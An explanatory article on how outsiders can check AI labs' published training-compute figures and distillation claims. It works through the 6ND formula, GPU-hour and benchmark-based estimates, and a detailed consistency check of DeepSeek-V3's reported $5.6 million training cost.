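# Checking AI labs' claims about training compute and distillation from public evidence

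## What do AI labs publish about how a model was trained?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of existing text to produce new text piece by piece. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called AI labs, publish some kind of document with most new releases. A few state how much computation the training took. Some also state whether other models wrote part of the training data, and many leave out one or both. People outside the lab can test these statements only against what the lab, and occasionally a third party, has made public.

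### The vocabulary of a training run

Labs count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Motif Technologies, for example, reports in *Motif 3* (2026) that it trained its Motif 3 model on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Labs do not all split text the same way, so the token count for the same text can differ between labs.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model groups many of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Motif 3 has 384 experts in most of its layers and selects eight per token, so about 13.2 billion of its 314 billion parameters are active. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one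 model of each kind, trained on the same number of tokens. The dense model has 8.59 billion parameters, all active. The mixture-of-experts model has 32.14 billion, of which 3.83 billion are active. It is nearly four times as large as the dense model but needs roughly half the arithmetic per token.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then combines fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the part of training that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

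Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used in both stages of training. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built under a Korean government programme, gives a plan of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 860,000 GPU-hours. No chip runs at its peak speed for all of that time, and utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves on useful arithmetic. An outsider can estimate training compute either from active parameters and tokens or from GPU-hours, peak chip speed and utilization.

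### Technical reports, system cards and what they leave out

A technical report is a lab's own account of its model, written by its staff and usually published without outside review. The lab decides what goes in, apart from a few items that laws now require. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), an essay on the personal site yage.ai, points out that the Chinese lab DeepSeek did put its paper on the reasoning model R1 through peer review at *Nature*. But referees judge the manuscript and do not repeat a training run of that size.

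The most informative reports tend to come with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For example, *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, 61 layers, 384 experts with eight used per token, 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, and the number of tokens processed per parameter update. It also names the chip, Nvidia's H800, and describes a layout that works on any multiple of 32 eight-chip machines. It does not state how many machines Moonshot used or for how long. A reader can therefore estimate the compute from parameters and tokens, but can't check the estimate against reported GPU-hours.

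With its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI stopped publishing even basic figures about the model's size and training. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard neural-network design for language), pre-trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method. The report's plots show the compute used for smaller test models only as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Readers can see that some test models used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but the report doesn't give the absolute amount for any of the models.

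The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI's documentation changed. OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3, but its documentation for the models after GPT-4 is scattered across launch posts, model pages and system cards. A system card mainly covers a model's safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and detailed on safety, but its section on data and training has only three paragraphs and gives no parameter count, token count or compute figure.

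OpenAI has given two partial figures for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. Without the run's duration, we can't calculate GPU-hours from this. The other figure is in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that the European Union requires. OpenAI had to choose one of three size ranges for its text data and ticked the highest, "More than 10 trillion tokens". Kimi K2 had already passed 10 trillion tokens a year earlier, so this range tells us very little about the size of Astra's dataset.

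Anthropic discloses about as much. The account of the training data in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins with a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and gives no quantities. *Behold Mythos!*, from the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of two other Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as undisclosed. By contrast, the LLM-jp-4 developers published the complete training configurations of both their models. Documents across this whole range are called "technical reports", so readers can't tell from the title how much a document discloses.

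### What distillation means

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. The word entered the field with Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who had something quite specific in mind. A network that sorts images into classes computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

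$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, which makes the small probabilities large enough to learn from. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's whole distribution at a high temperature because the probabilities of wrong answers carry information that a bare label doesn't. For example, a good network gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot.

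Distillation had a large effect in an experiment on handwritten digits. A big network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the big network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. It still got 98.6% of the test 3s right once they had corrected a single setting for that digit, because it had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the big network assigned to images of other digits.

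For a language model, the equivalent would be the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, at every position in a text. The teacher's owner has these probabilities, but a customer of a public chatbot or programming interface generally does not, because commercial services with closed models return finished text. A rival can use such a service for output distillation, which is training on the teacher's written answers alone. The answers may be short, or they may include a worked chain of reasoning. The yage.ai essay treats training on worked reasoning as a separate and much more effective technique.

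This difference is why people dispute the word. When Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distillation in early 2026, *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* objected that collecting answers and training on them is closer to copying homework and has almost nothing to do technically with the 2015 method. The objection is historically right, but usage had already changed. The essay itself notes that OpenAI sold a product feature called "distillation" in 2024 that worked from written outputs, and that DeepSeek's small models trained on R1's reasoning are also called distilled. The objection matters most for interpreting results, because those obtained with full probabilities, like the ones on the digits, do not show how much a student can gain from text.

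Labs also distil from their own models, and do so openly. Motif Technologies trained six specialist teachers by reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, by fine-tuning, and then merged the skills of all seven into one student. Moonshot used its earlier model K1.5, together with in-house specialist models, to write candidate answers for Kimi K2's post-training. Finding the word "distillation" or "synthetic data" in a report is therefore no sign of copying from a competitor. What counts is whose model did the teaching, and on this the documents are often vague:

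- *Kimi K2* describes a language model that rephrased texts for pre-training, and does not name it.
- OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for Astra, then adds "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming any.
- Anthropic attributes the synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 to "other models".

This wording leaves readers unable to rule out an unauthorised teacher from the documents, though it doesn't imply one. Contamination can also occur, where a lab accidentally includes text written by other models in its training data because the web pages it collected contained that text.

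### Consistency checks and verification

A consistency check tests whether published figures agree with one another and with known hardware. For example, Moonshot reports pre-training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million. Each step updates the model's parameters using one batch, so the run should have taken about 231,000 steps. A plot in the same report covers the entire training run, and the last label on its horizontal axis is 200,000 steps. A run of 231,000 steps would end a little beyond that label, so the figures agree. If the axis had stopped at 50,000, the token count, the batch size or the plot would have been wrong.

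Passing this consistency check is weaker evidence than failing it, because all three figures come from Moonshot, and a lab that wanted to misstate its token count could draw the plot to match. There is no sign that Moonshot did this. Verifying a claim requires evidence that the claimant does not control. Kimi K2's weights are public, so anyone can count the parameters. But the files do not record how many tokens the model was trained on, so the 15.5 trillion figure is consistent with Moonshot's other figures, but nobody outside the lab has verified it. The GPT-4 report gives no absolute figures to check.

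Access to a lab's internal records helps, though less than one might expect. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine non-public evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which is a different question from training compute or distillation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers get the judgement of a second party that has seen the records, which is much more than a consistency check offers, but they cannot examine those records themselves, and the records came from Anthropic.

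### Why a low compute figure raises the question of distillation

If a lab reports a strong model and a small amount of training compute, its engineers may have been unusually efficient, the figure may leave something out, or the model may have learned from another developer's model. In the last case, the figure can accurately count the student model's compute but exclude the teacher model's, which the student also benefited from.

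How much compute a student model saves through distillation depends on the stage of training. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* argues that copying answers saves research effort but not training compute, because the student still needs pre-training wherever its later training data comes from. That seems right for pre-training but too strong for post-training. The essay cites a DeepSeek comparison in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 25 points higher than the same base model trained by reinforcement learning from scratch, and used a fraction of the compute.

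Even in pre-training, model-written text can raise how much a student model learns per token. Moonshot tested this with an early version of Kimi K2 on a set of factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original texts, and 28.9% after a single pass over ten machine-written rephrasings. But for a given number of active parameters and training tokens, training takes about the same amount of computation whether people or models wrote the tokens. Suspected distillation is therefore a poor reason to doubt a pre-training compute figure that fits the published parameter and token counts. It is more relevant to how a model became so good with the compute its developer reports.

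## How is training compute calculated from a technical report?

Outsiders can estimate training compute from parameters and tokens or from GPU-hours. When a developer publishes neither, they can only infer compute from the model's test scores, which is far less accurate. The research group Epoch AI describes all three methods in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of notable AI models.

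### Counting the operations

Almost all of the arithmetic in a Transformer is matrix multiplication, with the parameters as weights. For every token, the chip multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the result to a running total. With these two operations per parameter, a forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, takes about $2N$ FLOP per token for a model with $N$ parameters.

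Training also needs a backward pass, to work out how the weights should change. At each layer, the software calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result for its own update. Each of these calculations is about as large as the forward multiplication. The backward pass therefore costs about $4N$, and the two passes together cost $6N$ per token. For $D$ training tokens:

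$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to study how language models improve with scale, and the estimate is now the usual shorthand. $D$ counts a token every time the model trains on it, so a text used four times counts four times.

The $6ND$ shorthand is fairly accurate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared it with an itemised count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the itemised count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the $6ND$ figure.

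The $6ND$ formula is less accurate for small models with large vocabularies. The table that converts tokens into numbers counts towards the parameters, but looking up a row in it takes almost no arithmetic. For the original Transformer of 2017, Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got $7.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. Applying $6ND$ to all 213 million parameters gives $9.6 \times 10^{18}$, over a third too much. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compared three versions of the formula, which treat vocabulary tables and attention differently, on the same training data. A fitted scaling exponent varied between 0.065 and 0.074 depending on the version. That difference matters when fitting scaling laws, but hardly at all when estimating total compute for a very large model, where the lookup table may hold less than 1% of the parameters.

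For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula this way to a list of open models. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The dense Qwen3-8B is one-fiftieth the size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens and used more compute, $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

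Kimi K2's published figures give:

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Using the 1.04 trillion total parameters by mistake would give $9.7 \times 10^{25}$, more than 30 times too much. The other choices change the estimate very little. A table in *Kimi K2* lists a more exact figure of 32.6 billion active parameters, which adds 2%. The training schedule also describes a final phase of 460 billion tokens that seems to be in addition to the 15.5 trillion, which would add another 3%. Both changes together would bring the estimate to $3.1 \times 10^{24}$.

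### Multiplying chips by hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilization}$$

Epoch AI illustrates it with ImageGPT, a model for generating images that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI's blog post says that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The post doesn't give the number format, so Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s. It also assumes 30% utilization:

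$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times (125 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

Two of the inputs here are guesses. The guess about utilization is fairly safe, since large distributed runs typically achieve 30–50%. The chips spend the rest of the time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. Even so, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has published enough detail, because that avoids guessing utilization.

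A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. A chip works faster on numbers that it stores in fewer bits. Nvidia puts the peak speed of its H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format, so picking the wrong one changes the estimate by a factor of two. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained on a single V100 for a week, but its developers reported neither the format nor whether they used the chip's special matrix units. Epoch AI therefore puts the possible error in its estimate at a factor of four. Epoch AI doesn't adjust its totals for format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, although the 8-bit operation is less precise and takes less time.

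The hardware method can also be used in reverse, to estimate GPU-hours from total compute. Kimi K2 was trained on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in these formats but slower connections between chips. Moonshot used FP8 only to store some intermediate results, not for calculation, so the 16-bit peak applies. At 30–50% utilization, $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would take between 1.7 and 2.8 million GPU-hours. If Moonshot published a GPU-hour figure far outside that range, the difference would need explaining.

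### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the inputs to both methods. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks it 169th of 248 models on an overall capability index, down from second of 67 at its release, but the model's age doesn't affect the arithmetic.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model is dense, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives $3.79 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the report itself states $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. The model card that Meta published with the weights adds that training took 30.84 million H100-hours. Dividing the operation count by what those chips could have done at peak speed gives the utilization at which the two methods agree:

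$$\frac{3.79 \times 10^{25}}{(30.84 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (989 \times 10^{12})} \approx 34.5\%$$

This figure is plausible but a little below the 38–43% that Meta reports for three configurations of the run. Most of the gap comes from lost time and from work that $6ND$ leaves out. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unplanned, and reported that useful training time was somewhat over 90% of the total. Idle chips presumably still add to GPU-hours, but they don't lower the utilization that engineers measure while training is running. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for this model gives $2.17 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than $6ND$. Using Nvidia's figure, the run took about $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the implied utilization rises to just under 38%.

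Meta's figures fit together well, but they could still be somewhat wrong. If Meta had published the GPU-hours and the token count but no utilization, any token count between about 13.6 and 22.6 trillion would have implied a utilization between 30% and 50%, which would have looked plausible. The check would catch a figure that is wrong by a factor of two or three, but not one that is wrong by 20%. The utilization figures make the check stricter, but they also come from Meta, so the compute figure has not been independently verified.

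The same model card gives hours for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models, which trained on at least 15 trillion tokens each. Their results are less tidy:

| Model | Compute from $6ND$ (FLOP) | H100-hours | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.46 million | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 7.0 million | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 30.84 million | 35% |

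The hours may cover more than the final pre-training run, or Meta may have spent less effort tuning the smaller runs, so the low figures don't necessarily mean the card contains an error. But someone who knew only the hours for the 8B model and assumed 40% utilization would have overestimated its compute almost threefold.

### Working back from benchmark scores

Some labs publish no parameters, tokens or hours. For their models, Epoch AI turns to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and the relation is often regular enough to fit a curve. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks for reference models whose compute it knows, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4. For each benchmark it then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs and flattens again. In its simplest form, the share of questions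 $s$ that a model answers correctly is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - m)}}$$

where $m$ is the value of $\log_{10} C$ at which models get half the questions right, and $k$ sets how steeply scores climb. To estimate the compute of an unknown model, Epoch AI reads the curve in the other direction, from score to compute:

$$\log_{10} C = m + \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{s}{1 - s}$$

It repeats this across benchmarks, leaves out some scores to check whether the fitted values stay reasonable, and combines the result with any information on the developer's chips.

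The second equation shows why easy tests are of little use. Moving from 90% to 95% correct shifts the estimate of $\log_{10} C$ almost four times as far as moving from 50% to 55%, so a few lucky answers near the top of the curve can change the estimate a lot. Llama 3.1 405B scores 85% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the best score on Epoch AI's page for the model is 88%. The gap on the overall index is much larger, at 128 against 173. MMLU scores can no longer show how far ahead the best models are, so they are even less useful for estimating how much compute those models took.

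A more serious problem is that the method assumes the unknown model turned compute into scores about as efficiently as the reference models did. This assumption is reasonable within one family of models. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta used small runs of at most $10^{22}$ FLOP and its older Llama 2 models to forecast the new model's score on a science test. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the forecast was only slightly too low, despite extrapolating across more than three orders of magnitude of compute. But Meta knew how it was going to train the model, while an outsider comparing different companies' models doesn't know how each was trained.

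Design alone can substantially change how much compute a model needs. Moonshot found that a model using one in 48 of its experts per token needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given level of prediction error than a model using one in eight. If the reference models all had the less efficient design, the curve would overestimate the compute of a model with the more efficient one by about that factor. For leading models of 2024, Epoch AI partly addressed this by fitting the curves only to reference models at least about as efficient as Llama 3.

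Post-training can distort a benchmark-based estimate even more. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning and also spent longer on each answer. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Their best guess is that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. Someone using a curve fitted to models without such training would attribute the whole improvement to a much larger training run. They would make the same mistake with a student model that had learned from a stronger teacher, because a benchmark-based estimate can't show whether a good score came from compute, efficiency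 or distillation.

### How wide the margins are

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval.

| Label | Margin in either direction | What puts an estimate there |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reported the figure, or reported everything needed except utilization |
| Likely | 10 times | A further input is ambiguous, such as MedBERT's number format |
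| Speculative | 31 times | Hardware, training time or other key inputs are themselves rough guesses |

GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch AI had to reconstruct its hardware and training time from secondhand reports. Llama 3.1 405B is in the first group, and its entry in the database's table of *Compute-intensive models* cites both Meta's stated total and the matching result from $6ND$. Llama's label overstates the doubt about its compute, since the two methods agree to within far less than a factor of three. A single label also covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain.

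The margins apply in both directions, which makes them easy to underestimate. A speculative estimate of $10^{26}$ FLOP covers a range from about $3 \times 10^{24}$, roughly Kimi K2's pre-training compute, to $3 \times 10^{27}$, about a thousand times more. Such an estimate is little help in testing a lab's claim unless the claim is extreme.

### What the simple formula leaves out

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. Its cost per token depends on the length of the text as well as on the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues included it in their full expression for the forward pass:

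$$2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d$$

Here $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the length of the text in tokens and $d$ the model's width. They dropped the second term because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the term adds 4% at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072. (Nvidia's 9% seems to be higher mainly because it includes pairs of tokens that the model masks out.)

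For pre-training, the extra attention on longer texts is a small correction. Meta used longer texts for only about 800 billion tokens, lengthening them in six stages. Even if all of those texts had been full length, the extra attention would have added only about 3% to the total. The correction can be larger for reinforcement learning on long tasks. Moonshot calculated that doubling Kimi K2's 64 attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel, would raise the arithmetic needed to run the model on 128,000 tokens by 83%. The existing heads must therefore already account for about 83% of the arithmetic at that length. A formula based only on parameters would miss most of the heads' share.

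Reinforcement learning also changes the cost per token, because the model has to write the answers that it then learns from. Writing takes $2N$ per token and training on the result takes the usual $6N$. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) both use the resulting figure of $8N$, and the latter applies it to the tokens of the prompt as well, since the model has to process those too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Kimi K2's reinforcement learning covered 1 trillion tokens:

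$$8 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

This would raise the total by 9%, from $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would need 11.6 trillion tokens to use as much compute as pre-training did. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. The same share for Kimi K2 would be about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 2.3 trillion tokens. The essay also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would soon have overtaken pre-training compute, so a pre-training figure alone is a less reliable guide to a recent model's total than it was for Llama 3.1.

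Even $8N$ can be too low. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a training method that penalises the model for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself. The copy also processes each answer, which adds another $2N$. Generating answers that are later discarded uses compute too. In post-training Llama 3, Meta typically had the model generate 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best. If the answers are of similar length, generating them takes between $20N$ and $60N$ for each token kept, compared with $6N$ for training on it.

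Scoring the answers also takes compute, and the amount varies. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute used for writing answers, updating the model and judging the answers. A simple rule that checks a final result uses almost no compute, while a second model that grades the reasoning uses a noticeable share of the total. Wilhelm recommends that papers publish this breakdown along with the total. Without it, an outsider who knows how many tokens a lab used for reinforcement learning still has to guess how much compute each token took.

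Whether training compute includes generating synthetic data is a matter of definition, because the arithmetic happens in a different model. If a model as large as the student rewrites a text, it uses about $2N$ per token to read the original and $2N$ per token to write the new version, while training the student on the result takes $6N$ per token. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its totals, whereas the European Union's AI Act includes it, so two correct totals for the same model can differ.

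Finally, $6ND$ describes one successful run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a whole project, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, again as a 90% interval. The estimate is based on information about GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's general AI infrastructure, so it may not hold for newer projects. Small planned experiments probably don't account for most of the extra compute. The largest of the test runs that Meta used to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B took $10^{22}$ FLOP, and it would take 3,800 of those to equal the final run. For Kimi K2, the 1.2 to 4 range would give a project total between $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The difference between one run and a whole project is also central to the argument over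 what DeepSeek-V3 cost.

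## Did DeepSeek-V3 really cost $5.6 million to train?

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. Less than a month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the US stock market fell sharply. Much of the alarm came from the training cost of $5.576 million given in V3's technical report. Some commentators doubted the figure, and many others took it for the full cost of building a leading AI model from nothing, which DeepSeek had never claimed.

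### What DeepSeek reported

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and divided the chip time into three stages:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extra training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
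| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so there was probably never a bill for $5.576 million. At $3 an hour, the same run would come to $8.4 million with no change in computation, so the claim to test is the number of GPU-hours.

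### Do the figures agree with one another?

The $6ND$ formula gives the operation count for pre-training:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

At the chips' 16-bit peak speed, the reported hours imply a utilization of:

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{(2.664 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (989 \times 10^{12})} \approx 35\%$$

Utilization is 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. Both percentages matter because DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers but kept attention and a few other sensitive operations in 16-bit or higher.

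The same calculation gave almost exactly 35% for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's model took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training and 11.5 times as much arithmetic, so DeepSeek got about as much useful work from each GPU-hour as Meta did. Nearly all of the saving comes from V3's design, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI ran this check and found the reported numbers "if anything high" for such a model. It calculated 23% of the 8-bit peak because it assumed a slower version of the H800 that fits a standard PCIe slot. DeepSeek's engineers later described their chips as the faster SXM version, for which the correct figure is 17%. Faster chips should need fewer hours, so the reported hours look even higher than they did in Epoch AI's check.

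Communication between chips probably explains the low utilization. Most of the experts that process a token are on other chips, so the chips constantly exchange data. Epoch AI estimated that sending tokens to their experts could take 11 days of a run of about 55 days if all the data went over the network between machines. That estimate covers only one direction of the traffic in the forward pass, and the whole exchange could easily have taken longer than the run. DeepSeek wrote software that sends data while the chips are calculating, and it restricted each token to experts on at most four machines.

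*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or one trillion in 3.7 days. The original report's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens also works out to 3.7 days on 2,048 chips. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per token, 13% more than $6N$, presumably because they include attention. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, that is 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 39% of the 16-bit peak, which matches the utilization they report. Both papers come from DeepSeek, so this is still a consistency check, although anyone inventing the numbers would have had to keep the two papers in agreement.

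The pre-training total may be slightly too low. Multiplying 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported 2,664,000 hours, so DeepSeek seems to have calculated the total from the cluster's normal speed instead of adding up logged hours. That calculation would leave out time lost to broken hardware, and Zhao and colleagues list machine crashes and chip failures among the problems of long runs. If the cluster was idle for 10% of the time, pre-training took just under 3 million hours and cost about $600,000 more than DeepSeek reported.

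As with Kimi K2, outsiders can use the public weights to verify the parameter count, but not the number of training tokens or GPU hours. Epoch AI calculated from the dimensions in the model's configuration file that the experts a token can be sent to hold 653 billion parameters, which fits the reported total of 671 billion.

### What would a false figure have looked like?

Most doubters suspected that DeepSeek had used more computation than it admitted. The check can show whether the reported hours were enough for a run of this size. For $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, other claims would have looked like this:

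| Claimed pre-training hours | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 231% | 115% | Impossible on these chips |
| 1.0 million | 92% | 46% | Over 2.5 times the speed DeepSeek reports |
| 1.8 million | 51% | 26% | Would pass |
| 2.664 million (reported) | 35% | 17% | Passes |
| 5.3 million | 17% | 9% | Wasteful but possible |

DeepSeek could have understated its hours by a third without anyone noticing. In the last row, it could even have halved them. If pre-training really took 5.3 million hours, reporting half that would have looked more normal than reporting the true figure. The check therefore rules out only a figure too low for any well-run cluster to achieve.

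Unreported extra training data would have been harder to fit into the reported hours. Training on twice as many tokens in that time would have required running at 69% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The 8-bit format makes that possible in principle, but that speed is twice what DeepSeek's own papers report.

DeepSeek has also released some of the software it used for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between chips. Other engineers can run it on similar hardware to test whether the claimed speeds are achievable. Such tests are better evidence than a comparison of published figures, but they can only show that the run could have gone as DeepSeek described.

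Some of the doubt about the reported GPU-hours came from V3's quality. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train but scores well below V3. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better model design, and perhaps better data. A good teacher model could also have contributed. Either way, V3's quality is weak evidence that the reported GPU-hours are too low.

### The final run, the research and the company's hardware

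DeepSeek wrote in its original report that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one feature of a model to see what difference it makes.) Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article that mostly criticised how people read and used the number, later added a note quoting DeepSeek's caveat.

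The excluded experiments used substantial compute. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger model resembled DeepSeek-V2, the company's previous model, which has 21 billion active parameters. Training it once in each format to test this one technique would take about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or roughly 8% of V3's pre-training compute.

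No outsider knows how much compute all the experiments took. Interconnects guesses that pre-training experiments took two to four times the reported compute, based on labs' common practice of trying out ideas on thousands of small models first. The author's team at the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models to arrive at the recipe for Tülu 3. Including the final run, that guess puts the project at $17–28 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. The range that Cottier and colleagues derived from other labs' projects would give $7–22 million. Neither total includes salaries. V3's report has 139 technical authors, and Interconnects thinks that running the whole company costs closer to $500 million a year.

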